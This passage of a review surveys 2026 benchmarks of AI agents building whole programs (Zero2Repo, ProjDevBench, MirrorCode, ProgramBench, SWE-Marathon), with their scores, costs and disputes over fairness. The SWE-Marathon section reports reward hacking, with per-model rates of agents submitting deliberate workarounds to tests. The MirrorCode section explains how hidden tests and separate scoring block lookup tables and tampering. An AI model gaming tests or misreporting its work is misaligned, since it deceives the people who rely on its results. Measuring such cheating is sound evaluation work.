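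Attempts that narrowly failed often got only one or two rules wrong. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra failed two of the 507 tests for the parser for YAML, a data format. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one of the 388 tests for a detector of prose patterns. No agent solved the navigation filter, which estimates a moving object's position, but the best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests.

Yang and colleagues have not traced the failed tests to their causes, but chance seems to play a large part. In OpenCode, GPT-6 Astra passed the YAML task it had failed in Codex. It also failed four tasks it had passed in Codex, although it passed at least 98.5% of the tests in each. A fixed gap in the model's knowledge would more likely have caused failures in both harnesses.

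Other runs did not come close to passing. Of the 172 unsuccessful runs, 28 hit the two-hour limit and 19 ended without a submission. Qwen3.8 Max had ten of the 28 timeouts and failed only one other task, so its score was limited mainly by its speed.

The agents may also have memorized some of the original projects. They solved the 11 tasks based on well-known projects in 51% of runs and the six later ones in 31%, though the later tasks may be harder. Ding and colleagues tested for copying directly by measuring the share of 12-token sequences in the generated code that also appear in the original project. For Claude Opus 5, this share exceeded half on 25 of 186 tasks, and the model solved those tasks 9.6 percentage points more often than the rest. Even if copying caused that whole difference, it would add only about 1.3 points to the model's overall score. The method can't detect when a model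 reproduces a library's behavior from memory but writes new code.

### A code review on top of the tests

*ProjDevBench*, from February 2026, adds a language model's review of the code. Its 20 problems come from a website that automatically grades university students' programming assignments. According to its problem list, only five must be built from scratch, and the other 15 supply part of the code. Agents may submit between two and 18 times per problem, and they learn whether a program was wrong, crashed or ran too slowly, so the benchmark measures debugging with feedback as well as building from a description.

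Tests count for 80% of the score and the review for 20%. The review checks for broken rules that tests can miss, such as a forbidden library or an altered template. It also found agents that had finished their code but never uploaded it to the shared repository. The model's decisions on whether a submission broke a rule matched human experts' decisions 85% of the time.

The researchers tested 16 combinations of six agent products and various models, and the review barely changed their ranking. The top six stayed the same, seventh and eighth swapped places, and GitHub Copilot with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 12th to 14th.

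This is mostly a result of the weighting, since review scores count for only 20% of the total and correct output largely determines the ranking. On review scores alone, the overall winner, Codex with GPT-5, would come seventh, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would move from seventh to first. Following the rules and producing correct output are evidently different skills.

### How much design the document already contains

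A test is fair only if the document states everything the test checks, and each statement settles a question the agent would otherwise have to answer. Zero2Repo's Tomlparse task shows how far this goes. The agent must build a parser for TOML, a format for configuration files. One entry in the interface contract begins:

`loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`

This line fixes the function's name, the order of its inputs and the default converter for decimal numbers. The user may supply a different converter, for example to avoid rounding errors, but must pass it by name. The contract continues: "Integers, strings, booleans, and date-times are not passed through this converter." If the input isn't text, the function must raise a `TypeError`. If the converter returns a list or a dictionary, the function must raise a `ValueError`, not the error it uses for invalid TOML.

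The agent still decides how to read the text, which data structures to use and how to divide the code into files. But the contract specifies what should happen when a converter returns a list, which the parser could mistake for part of the configuration file. Someone asked only to "write a TOML parser" might never consider that case. Such rules come from finished software that its developers have often revised for years. The median original project in *E2E-SWE* has 754 recorded changes.

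Yang and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the contract fixes only what a user can observe, which fairly describes their documents. *NL2Repo-Bench* instead claims that agents get no scaffolding or signatures. That claim is harder to defend, and the objection is correct for this benchmark, because its instructions to annotators require every signature and the complete directory layout. *TestSuiteBench* calls these specifications "extremely detailed", and Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Repo0*, write that they bypass the design stage.

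The most convincing answer comes from Ding and colleagues, who accept the limit. They divide development into two stages. A person and a model first write a precise specification, and an agent then builds the software from it. Their benchmark measures only the second stage. A high score on any of these benchmarks therefore shows that an agent can carry out detailed decisions, but is much weaker evidence that it could have made them. Zero2Repo's models did write such specifications, but they had access to the finished code.

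If researchers remove the design from the requirements document, the tests no longer fit the code that agents write. For *Repo0*, two engineers deleted the structural hints and function details from descriptions of six Python projects, so a language model had to adapt the tests to each agent's code. This made the scoring less reliable. On the three projects with published details, even the original code passed only 94% to 96% of the tasks.

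The results still suggest that design matters a great deal. On the statistics library statsmodels, a simple agent running GPT-5 mini passed none of the tasks, while the same model passed 85.5% with a method that plans and revises the architecture before writing code. Chen and colleagues used the same procedure for writing and repairing code in both cases, so the gap comes mainly from the planning. However, GPT-5 mini is weak by late 2026 standards, and current models may plan well enough without this method.

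A benchmark can also test design choices through their effects, as *ProjDevBench* does by limiting time and memory. In one problem, a program ranks teams in a programming contest and updates the table as hidden results come in. Agents wrote programs that were too slow because they re-sorted every team after each update instead of moving just one. About 14% of all submissions across the benchmark exceeded the time limit. But these limits catch only the choices that affect speed or memory, so a program that is hard to extend can still pass.

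## Command-line programs rebuilt without their source code: MirrorCode

Even a long requirements document can omit something the tests check. MirrorCode reduces this problem by giving the agent a finished program to imitate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, built the benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR also supported the work with a grant. The two groups first described the benchmark in April 2026 and released the full version in June.

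All 25 reference programs run from the command line, where a user types a command and reads the text output. They include small Unix utilities, data query tools, bioinformatics software, interpreters (programs that run code in a particular language), and programs for cryptography and compression.

### What the agent sees and what it must match

The agent receives the manual, a set of sample tests, and the reference program, which it can run any number of times but cannot read. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original code or download third-party packages.

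Suppose the reference program picks columns out of a table. The manual explains how to name the columns, but probably not what happens when someone names a column twice, or one that doesn't exist. The agent can try both on the original program and copy the result. Its own version must print exactly the same text as the original, both in the normal output and in the separate channel for error messages, so even a missing comma in an error message fails the test.

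Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which Epoch AI took from the program's own test suite, real data, and new cases written with the help of language models. The original program's output always counts as correct, even when it results from a bug, so an agent that fixes the bug fails the test. The output must match exactly, which also limits the benchmark to programs that always print the same text for the same input.

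### How the scoring stops lookup tables and copying

On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden from the agent. If a program had 1,000 tests, the agent would see about 660. It could pass those by storing their answers in a table and printing them on request, but the table would have no answers for the other 340. The program would therefore not count as solved, because that requires passing all 1,000 tests.

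A wrapper around the reference program fails too, because the evaluators score the code in a separate environment that does not contain the reference program. They also compare the outputs outside the agent's workspace, so the agent cannot tamper with the scoring.

An honest agent still gets far more feedback than most programmers do. The harness lets it run the visible tests, about two thirds of the total, at any time without ending the session. The agent can therefore keep testing and correcting its work. For other inputs, it can run the reference program to see the correct output. MirrorCode thus measures how well an agent builds software when it can always look up the right answer.

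### Results in June 2026

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives these scores from the launch:

| Model | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% |

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) describes the score as the average of each program's solve rate. If a model makes six attempts at a program and four of them pass every test, that program counts as 67% in the average. The score is therefore close to pass@1.

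The results are better when only the best attempt at each program counts. Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 466*, quotes the researchers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Another four had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests, and the last four had no run that passed that many. Clark also quotes their estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

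Epoch AI classes ten of the 25 programs as small and the rest as medium or large. The small programs raise the scores considerably. If Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt all ten perfectly in every run, they would account for 40 of its 56 points, and the other 16 would correspond to a solve rate of about 27% on the 15 medium and large programs. That is the minimum for those 15, and the actual rate was higher if the model sometimes failed on small programs. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a minimum of 7%.

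The 17 perfect rebuilds include at most ten small programs, so at least seven medium or large programs had a perfect run.

### Whether any large program was solved

Accounts of the June results seem to conflict on whether any model solved a large task. The Decoder reports that none did. Clark quotes the researchers as writing that models rebuilt large programs, and they name gotree and the even larger pkl, Apple's configuration language.

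A footnote on Epoch AI's project page explains most of the difference. The main text says that Claude Opus 4.7 "solved" gotree, but the footnote adds that even the best versions failed one test and so do not strictly count as solved. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect and calls them successful. The Decoder's statement follows the strict rule, under which agents had solved no large program by June 2026. If pkl is also in the large group, as its size suggests, its best version must have narrowly failed too.

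### gotree, and the programs that resisted

Biologists use gotree to read and edit phylogenetic trees, which are diagrams of how species or genes descend from common ancestors. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at a cost of $100 to $400.

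The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a command that edits the dates attached to a tree. Most users would never notice, but someone who relies on that command might get a wrong result without warning.

The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and reformats it. They also did badly on giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library that checks whether an email comes from its stated sender. These three are probably among the four programs that never passed 99% of their tests.

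The likely reason is the variety of possible inputs. Most of gotree's commands perform a well-defined operation on one kind of data, whereas a Python formatter has to accept almost any Python file and break every long line exactly where the original does. One small difference in its layout rules can cause it to fail many tests. Failed runs in MirrorCode typically still pass 90% or more of the tests, so an agent can reproduce most of a program's behavior and still be far from a perfect copy.

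The number of lines in the original program is a poor guide to how hard it is to rebuild. Clark lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, more than gotree and pkl combined, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. The figure presumably covers the whole toolkit that the command belongs to. Claims that an AI rebuilt a program of so many thousand lines therefore need caution, because the agent may have had to reproduce only part of what those lines do.

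A reader commenting on the launch announcement in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argues that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can split the work into small, easy pieces. This fairly describes a toolkit like gotree, where many of the 40 commands can be written and tested separately. It fits pkl less well, because the parts of a programming language have to work together. A mistake in how the program reads an expression affects everything it later calculates. The argument also doesn't explain why ruff, a code checker made up largely of separate rules, was the hardest target.

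Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes more broadly from the results that agents can orient themselves in an unfamiliar environment and learn how an alien program works purely from its inputs and outputs. The agents did need investigative skill to decide what to try. But they also had the manual and a large set of sample tests, so the program was much less alien than Clark suggests.

### Why the budget matters

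Many software engineering benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10 of computing, according to Epoch AI. If Claude Opus 4.7 spent money at a steady rate on gotree, a $10 limit would have ended its 14-hour run after about 33 minutes. The model would have scored zero, and nobody could have told whether it lacked the skill or the time.

The 19-day run that cost $2,600 was an attempt at one of the largest programs. It cost about $5.70 an hour on average, and at that rate a $10 limit would have stopped it within two hours. The run shows that an agent can keep working on one program for weeks, though working longer doesn't by itself make the program correct.

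A run of this length produces far more text than a model can take in at once. The harness therefore uses *compaction*, which condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can continue. Compaction doesn't change the agent's files, but the agent may have to rediscover details that the condensed record leaves out.

Newer models are not always cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost about a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Scores are therefore easier to interpret when reported with their costs.

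### The leaderboard's different rules

Epoch AI also runs a leaderboard that it updates regularly, with different rules from the June study:

| | June 2026 study | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | all 25 | the 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages the agent must use | six for small and medium programs | two, generally Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, with a different budget for large programs | 10 billion |
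| Time limit | none | 7 days |

Each model makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks (15 programs in two languages), for 90 attempts in total. The score is again the average share of attempts that pass every test.

These changes push the scores in different directions. Leaving out the small programs makes the leaderboard harder, while the larger budget gives agents ten times as many tokens for a medium program. The seven-day limit would have cut off the 19-day run. Half the score comes from Go and half from Ada, which has much less public code for models to learn from. With 15 programs, each one is worth almost seven percentage points.

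A leaderboard score of 56% would probably be more impressive than Claude Opus 4.7's 56% in June, since none of it could come from small programs.

The June scores also no longer reflect what the best agents can do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Neither model was public when MirrorCode launched, and both would very likely beat the June scores under the same rules.

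### How much the models may have remembered

The reference programs are open source, so models could have memorized them, and the researchers screened for signs of this. If memorization explained the results, agents should have succeeded on the programs that models remembered and failed on the others. The results did not follow that pattern, so Epoch AI concludes that memorization was not the main explanation, though it cannot rule out that memorization helped.

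Both parts of that conclusion seem right. The successes suggest that an agent can rebuild a program without having memorized it, and the failures show that memorizing some of it isn't enough. But the programs also differ in difficulty, so a model might fail on a very hard program it partly remembers and rebuild an easy one from scratch. To measure how much memory helps, researchers would have to compare remembered and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty, and 25 programs contain few such pairs.

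A screen can also miss weaker kinds of memory. A model that can't recite a program's code may still know how its programmers organized it, which algorithms they chose, or how similar programs usually handle the same problem. Human experts use this kind of knowledge too, so it is hard to distinguish contamination from experience.

Making agents write in another language offers some protection against memorization. A model that had memorized gotree's Go code could not copy it directly into an Ada program, since the two languages have different syntax and standard libraries. It could still translate the code from memory, which is easier than designing the program.

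Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 programs as test tasks and keeps three private. Keeping those three private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact tests, but it doesn't remove the original programs from the training data. Epoch AI expects the abilities it measured to carry over to code that no model has seen. The most direct check would use programs whose source code has never been public.

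## Two hundred programs rebuilt from their executables: ProgramBench

ProgramBench uses the same kind of task as MirrorCode, with eight times as many programs. Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released it in May 2026 after having AI agents do most of the preparation. In the first results, no model completely rebuilt any of the 200 programs. Epoch AI had reported successful rebuilds in MirrorCode only a month earlier, so people argued about whether to blame the models or the benchmark.

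### The task and the programs

The agent receives a compiled program (the finished file that a computer runs), its user documentation, and any files it could not reasonably make itself, such as images. It must write source code and a script that turns the code into a working program. The agent chooses the language, files and data structures. It sees no tests and has no internet access. It can run the original program but cannot read the file's contents, so it cannot use a decompiler to turn the program back into readable code.

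The programs come from open-source projects, nearly all written in Rust, Go, C or C++, and range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. The easier tasks include small tools such as the file finder fzf. The harder ones include FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, the database SQLite, and the interpreter for PHP, a language used to build websites. The typical program is much smaller than these three, since half of the programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines, roughly half the size of gotree.

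### How an agent wrote the hidden tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. Unlike the agents that later took the benchmark, it could read each program's source code and existing tests. For every program it worked through the same procedure:

1. It ran the original on many inputs and recorded what a user could observe, such as the printed text or the files the program created.
2. It turned these records into tests.
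3. It measured which lines of the original code the tests had run, and wrote new inputs to reach the rest.
4. An automatic checker flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirmed that the program exited normally, and the agent rewrote them.
5. The pipeline discarded any test that the original did not pass every time, or that a dummy program could pass.

This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, while the projects' own tests ran 56.8%. On 12 projects whose developers had written tests for the whole program, the new tests ran slightly fewer lines than the developers' tests, 62.2% against 66.1%. The new tests ran only 46.7% of FFmpeg's lines, so an agent could pass all of them without reproducing most of what the code does.

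### From zero to the first solved program

Yang and colleagues tested nine models at their default settings. The table shows the five largest, with averages per program.

| Model | Resolved | Almost resolved | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
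| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

The four smaller models also scored zero on both measures. Claude Opus 4.7's 3% means it passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs.

An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 only about 46% of the time. The almost-resolved rate is much less strict, since a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still count as almost resolved.

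For about a week, no model had solved any of the programs. On May 12, Lieret (2026), who led the ProgramBench work with Yang, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one. It succeeded at two settings that make the model reason for longer, "high" and "xhigh", writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. At xhigh, it also did significantly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on every measure.

BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* traces GPT-5.5's failure at its default setting to two bugs. On the command line, a double dash marks the end of the options, but GPT-5.5's program treated it as an unknown option, printed the help text and stopped. The program also treated a moment without keyboard input as the end of all input and stopped reading the keyboard, so its screen saver could no longer detect key presses. Both bugs are small, and more careful testing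 could have caught them.

Some later scores are hard to attribute to a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its safety filters refused some requests and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so a score listed under Claude Fable 5 may be Claude Opus 4.8's. The filters looked for cybersecurity requests, among others, and ProgramBench may have triggered them because its instructions begin by calling the task reverse engineering.

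Scores seem to have risen a great deal by the autumn, but the later figures are secondhand and less well documented than the May results. Unofficial copies of the leaderboard suggest that the best almost-resolved rate was near 70% in October, and that a separate run by Vals AI in November fully resolved about 19% of tasks. The two figures are compatible because a model can get most programs nearly right but few of them perfect.

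### What held the early scores down

The median run used 868 commands for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 157 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 for GPT-5.4. Models spent about a quarter to a third of their actions examining the original program, which for GPT-5.4 comes to around five commands per program. One command can run the program several times, but five is still very few for learning how an unfamiliar tool behaves. GPT-5.4 also wrote nearly all its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed a file after creating it.

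So GPT-5.4's zero is weak evidence of what it could have done with more persistence. But persistence alone was not enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more than five times as many commands as Claude Opus 4.7, cost seven times as much, and scored lower.

Agents had six hours and 1,000 steps per program, and they submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially constrain performance. This seems right for most models, although Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 programs and might have gained a little from a longer limit. More work might still have improved the programs that agents submitted voluntarily. The agents had no sample tests to show them what was still wrong, so many probably stopped because they had found nothing left to fix.

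The harness's effect on scores is unknown because all nine models used the same one, mini-SWE-agent. Its designers kept it simple so that differences in score would come from the models. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News suggested splitting the work among agents that analyze the program, write the code and review it. Yang and colleagues note that such teams showed no consistent advantage on SWE-bench, but fixing one bug, as in SWE-bench, leaves much less work to divide than building a whole program.

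The clearest evidence is that GPT-5.5 failed at its default effort setting and succeeded at two higher ones. These results, from a handful of runs on one program, show that the default settings understated ability, but not by how much.

### The dispute over the first result

A researcher who worked on MirrorCode commented on Hacker News that they suspected the ProgramBench team was "either under-eliciting the AIs, or their tasks are unfair/impossible", or both. Under-eliciting a model means testing it in a way that doesn't bring out what it can do. The researcher found it strange that Claude Opus 4.6 could not finish even the smallest tools in ProgramBench, because it had rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to gotree's size.

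Another commenter thought the results were consistent, since SQLite and FFmpeg are far more complex than most of MirrorCode's programs. The MirrorCode researcher replied that those two are the hardest of the 200 and that no agent had solved the easiest ones either. The researcher has the stronger argument, because program size can explain why agents failed on FFmpeg but not why they failed on a tool with a few hundred lines.

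The two benchmarks differ in other ways that matter more:

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Size of originals | small Unix utilities to pkl | 212 to 2.7 million lines |
| Tests the agent can see | about two thirds | none |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Programming language | assigned | the agent's choice |
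| Preparation | many manual checks | mostly automatic |

The sample tests are probably the most important difference. A MirrorCode agent can use them to learn which behaviors count and check whether it has reproduced them. A ProgramBench agent that overlooks a feature has no such signal that it is missing. Spending also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 used $251 to rebuild gotree, about 66 times its average cost per program in ProgramBench. According to the MirrorCode researcher, a full budget of one billion tokens cost $550 in the preliminary study.

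The tests have been called unfair because their writer had read the source code and could test features that someone without the code might never find. Yang and colleagues answer that an agent can discover any expected behavior by running the same command on the original program. They also audited all 200 tasks and report finding no tests that used undocumented options or subcommands.

The LessWrong post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* offers a counterexample from seqtk, a toolkit for biological sequences. The hidden tests for seqtk include two subcommands, including `kfreq`, that the post's writer could not find in the documentation given to the agent. If that is correct, the audit missed at least one case. The argument about running the same command doesn't help here either, because an agent has no reason to try a subcommand it has never heard of.

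Documentation can also be too thin to be useful. A Hacker News commenter who downloaded the FFmpeg task found little more than a short file referring readers to the online manual, which the agent could not access. FFmpeg's built-in help lists its options but doesn't explain how to decode a video format whose specification runs to hundreds of pages. An agent would have to work that out from examples or already know it.

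Yang and colleagues describe removing tests that the original program fails. A reader of the LessWrong post noticed that a task had 79 tests marked as ignored for this reason, and took this as a sign that the tests were unsound. The complaint seems mistaken, since the label most likely means that those tests had been filtered out.

Unfair tests could explain some of the failures under the strict rule, where a single impossible test makes a program unsolvable. They are a poor explanation for the low almost-resolved rate. A typical program would need about 39 unfair tests before a perfect rebuild of everything documented scored below 95% on its tests, and most programs would need that many to explain a rate of 3%. Programs with sparse manuals, such as FFmpeg, may well have that many, but small tools usually list their commands in the help text. The better explanation for most of the shortfall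 in May is that the models did too little work, had no feedback, and were weaker than later models. The autumn figures support this if they are even roughly right, because a model could not pass 95% of the tests on 70% of the tasks if unfair tests made that score impossible on most of them.

In an interview with Snorkel AI, an AI data company, Yang responded to the claim that ProgramBench is impossible by saying that people had said the same about SWE-bench. Scores on SWE-bench did rise steeply, which showed that most of its problems could be solved. But OpenAI audited some of the difficult problems and found serious flaws in most of them, so the skeptics were right about many of the problems that remained. ProgramBench may follow the same course, with unfair tests causing a larger share of the remaining failures as models improve.

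Commenters on both sites also asked how well humans would do. Yang and colleagues report no human attempts, so nobody knows whether a skilled programmer with the same manual and six hours would score above zero.

### Shorter programs in fewer files

Because agents choose their own structure, ProgramBench shows how they organize code by default. Yang and colleagues compared the human originals with 207 rebuilds that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the median original, and 85% of the rebuilds were shorter than their originals. The median number of files fell from 15 to 3, and 67% of the rebuilds had fewer levels of folders.

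The agents wrote far fewer functions, and these were somewhat longer:

| Model | Functions, original | Functions, rebuild | Lines per function, original | Lines per function, rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The originals differ from row to row because each model passed 75% of the tests on a different set of programs.

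Some of the difference in length is unrelated to style. A rebuild in this sample may fail up to a quarter of its tests, so it can be shorter because it lacks features. The originals also contain code that no test covers. And 36% of all runs used Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Go for the same job.

The preference for a few large files is harder to explain away, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Several programmers on Hacker News said they work the same way because keeping related code together makes it easier to follow. Another said models do split up their code when asked to plan the files first. ProgramBench doesn't score structure and nobody will maintain these programs, so an agent loses nothing by using a few large files. They would cause problems only later, if someone tried to extend the code.

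### What training on similar tasks would change

All 200 originals are public, so much of their code was probably in the models' training data. To check how much this helped, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required each agent to use a different language from the original. If agents mainly reproduced memorized code, scores should have fallen for every model. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest.

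This is only weak evidence against memorization. In half of the ordinary runs, the agents chose a different language anyway, so the new rule only excluded an option they hadn't taken. A model can also translate remembered code. The rise for the GPT models may mean that they often pick a language that doesn't suit them, since the rule pushed more agents toward Python.

The effect of training models on this kind of task is a newer question. Yang and colleagues say their pipeline can produce training data as well as tests. It needs only an open-source project that compiles into a program, and they capped model costs at $9 per project. At that cap, the model costs for 10,000 practice programs would be at most $90,000, very little for a leading AI company. ProgramGym, from October 2026, provides training environments for rebuilding programs.

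Training on other programs is legitimate, and much of what a model would learn is useful. It might learn to try unusual inputs, compare its output with the original's more often, and keep working when it would previously have submitted. Training should correct faults like GPT-5.4's stopping after 17 commands, and a higher score would then reflect a real gain in skill.

The gain could still be narrow. A model might learn which edge cases an AI test writer tends to choose and concentrate on those. It would also get better at consulting a finished program, which a person who wants new software doesn't have. If the practice set included any of the 200 test programs, or close copies of them, the score would partly measure memorization.

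Developers could separate these effects by testing a model before and after such training, using programs that were never public and tasks without a reference program, such as those in Vibe Code Bench and Zero2Repo. If only the ProgramBench score rose, the model would have improved at copying programs but not at building them from a description.

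## Projects estimated at 40 to 400 expert hours: SWE-Marathon

Most programs in MirrorCode and ProgramBench serve one person on one computer. Commercial software often has to serve many people at once over a network, through an interface they can understand. SWE-Marathon includes several projects of this kind. Abundant AI, a company that builds training environments for leading AI developers, released the benchmark in June 2026 with researchers from several universities and other companies. Each of its 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, according to the task writers' estimates, which were not based on timed work.

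### A compiler and five clones

Eight tasks require reproducing existing libraries and tools, five require cloning well-known products, five involve machine learning, and two are optimization problems. Some tasks come with part of the code already written. For example, one starts from an unfinished interpreter in which the task's author planted two bugs.

The C compiler task, inspired by an experiment at Anthropic, requires the agent to build a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions the processor can run. The agent must write every stage of the translation in Rust and may use the standard compiler, gcc, only to assemble and link the result. The evaluators then compile about 900 C programs with both the agent's compiler and gcc, and the agent fails if any program behaves differently between the two.

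The five clones also start from nothing:

| Product | What the agent must build | Tests | Interface check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | team chat on three servers that survives the crash of any one | 143 | required |
| Excel | spreadsheet with about 75 functions, pivot tables and shared editing | 18 | required |
| Mastodon | social network that accepts the same requests as Mastodon | 22 | required |
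| S3 | file storage that works with Amazon's own client software | 22 | optional |
| Stripe | payment service that works with Stripe's own Python library | 12 | none |

The Stripe task has only a dozen tests, but passing them requires a lot. Stripe's library normally sends requests to Stripe's servers, but the evaluators redirect it to the agent's service. A shop with a bad connection may send the same payment request twice, so the service has to recognize the repeat and charge the customer only once. It also has to notify the shop of each event with a signed message, and try again later if the shop's server doesn't respond properly.

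On most tasks, the agent can run visible tests while it works, but stricter hidden tests determine the result. Depending on the task, the evaluators also add a comparison with the original software, a speed requirement, or a search for forbidden shortcuts.

### The lower of two scores

A browser agent also tests the finished Slack, Excel and Mastodon clones, and each clone receives the lower of its function and interface scores.

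Desai and colleagues illustrate why with a Slack clone that passed all the server tests. Its registration window never went away, so users could not reach the chat behind it. The clone fails under the lower score, but an average would have given it at least half marks even though nobody could use it.

Under this rule, one wrong verdict from the browser agent can also cause a correct clone to fail. SWE-Marathon doesn't report how often the agent agrees with people.

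### Results in June 2026

SWE-Marathon tested nine models in 13 combinations of model and harness. Six combinations used a harness from a commercial coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex, and seven used Terminus 2, an open-source harness. Each combination made five attempts at every task, for 1,300 attempts in total, and none solved more than 30%. In a conference talk, Desai and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did best, at 26%, and that GPT-5.5 in Codex reached 12%. With 100 attempts per combination, the standard error is three to four percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

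Attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens, of which the agents wrote only about 0.5%, or roughly 140,000. Most of the rest was repeated input, because the harness resends the accumulated record to the model at every step. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million.

Longer attempts were no more successful. When the researchers ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. The Terminus 2 harness condensed its record in 71 attempts, and none of them passed, compared with 8.9% of its other attempts. Condensing may have lost important information, but agents that get stuck also run longer and fill up their record, so the condensing could equally be a symptom of being stuck.

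Repetition is an easier warning sign to spot, because someone supervising a long run could see it in the log without understanding the code. One agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% for attempts with the least repetition and 3.2% for those with the most.

### How the agents failed

The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed attempts and choose one main cause for each:

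| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 219 | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent's own checks were inadequate | 21 | 4.0% |

These 526 failures come from ten of the tasks, none of which are product clones. The researchers began with 746 failed attempts and dropped 220, of which 141 had crashed before the agent did anything. The main run included only 650 attempts at these ten tasks, so some of the 746 failures must come from other runs. Nobody has checked GPT-5.5's labels against another model's, so the shares are a rough guide.

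The paper's summary highlights weak self-checking, agents declaring a task infeasible, and stopping early. These look minor in the table, where weak self-checking is the main cause of only 4% of failures. GPT-5.5 found some sign of weak self-checking in 524 of the 526 failures, but that count is less informative than it looks, since almost any fault in a submitted program is one that the agent's own tests missed.

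The table has no separate row for cases where the agent declares a task infeasible. Such a failure counts as stopping early if the agent gives up after a brief look, and as reward hacking if it tries to cheat instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cheat on one project after concluding, about 25 steps in, that honest work could not succeed.

Some of the failed attempts came very close to passing. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler with two known failures among the 780 visible tests. On the interpreter task, the same model's program passed all 34,212 of the model's own checks but failed the official tests, which included invalid programs that the interpreter should have rejected. The model's checks had not caught that the interpreter accepted them.

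The timeouts are harder to interpret because the agents don't know their time limits, which range from two to ten hours. Vibe Code Bench, by contrast, warns its agents half an hour before the end. An agent that knew its limit might have saved a working version in time, but this would not have been enough in every case. For example, GLM 5.1 was passing 42.8% of the main tests when it ran out of time on a programming tool for Java after three hours.

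### How often agents cheated

SWE-Marathon measured reward hacking by having a language model read the full record of each of the 1,300 attempts, the submitted code and the test results. The model gave each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more means the agent took at least one step toward cheating, and 0.85 or more means the submitted program contained a deliberate way around the tests.

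By this count, agents tried to cheat in 179 attempts (13.8%) and submitted the result in 132 (10.2%). None of the 132 earned a pass. The rates differed greatly between models:

| Model | Attempts | Submitted a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 2.0% |
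| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 0% |

Cheating was cheap. It took between 5% and 45% of the tokens that honest attempts at the same task used.

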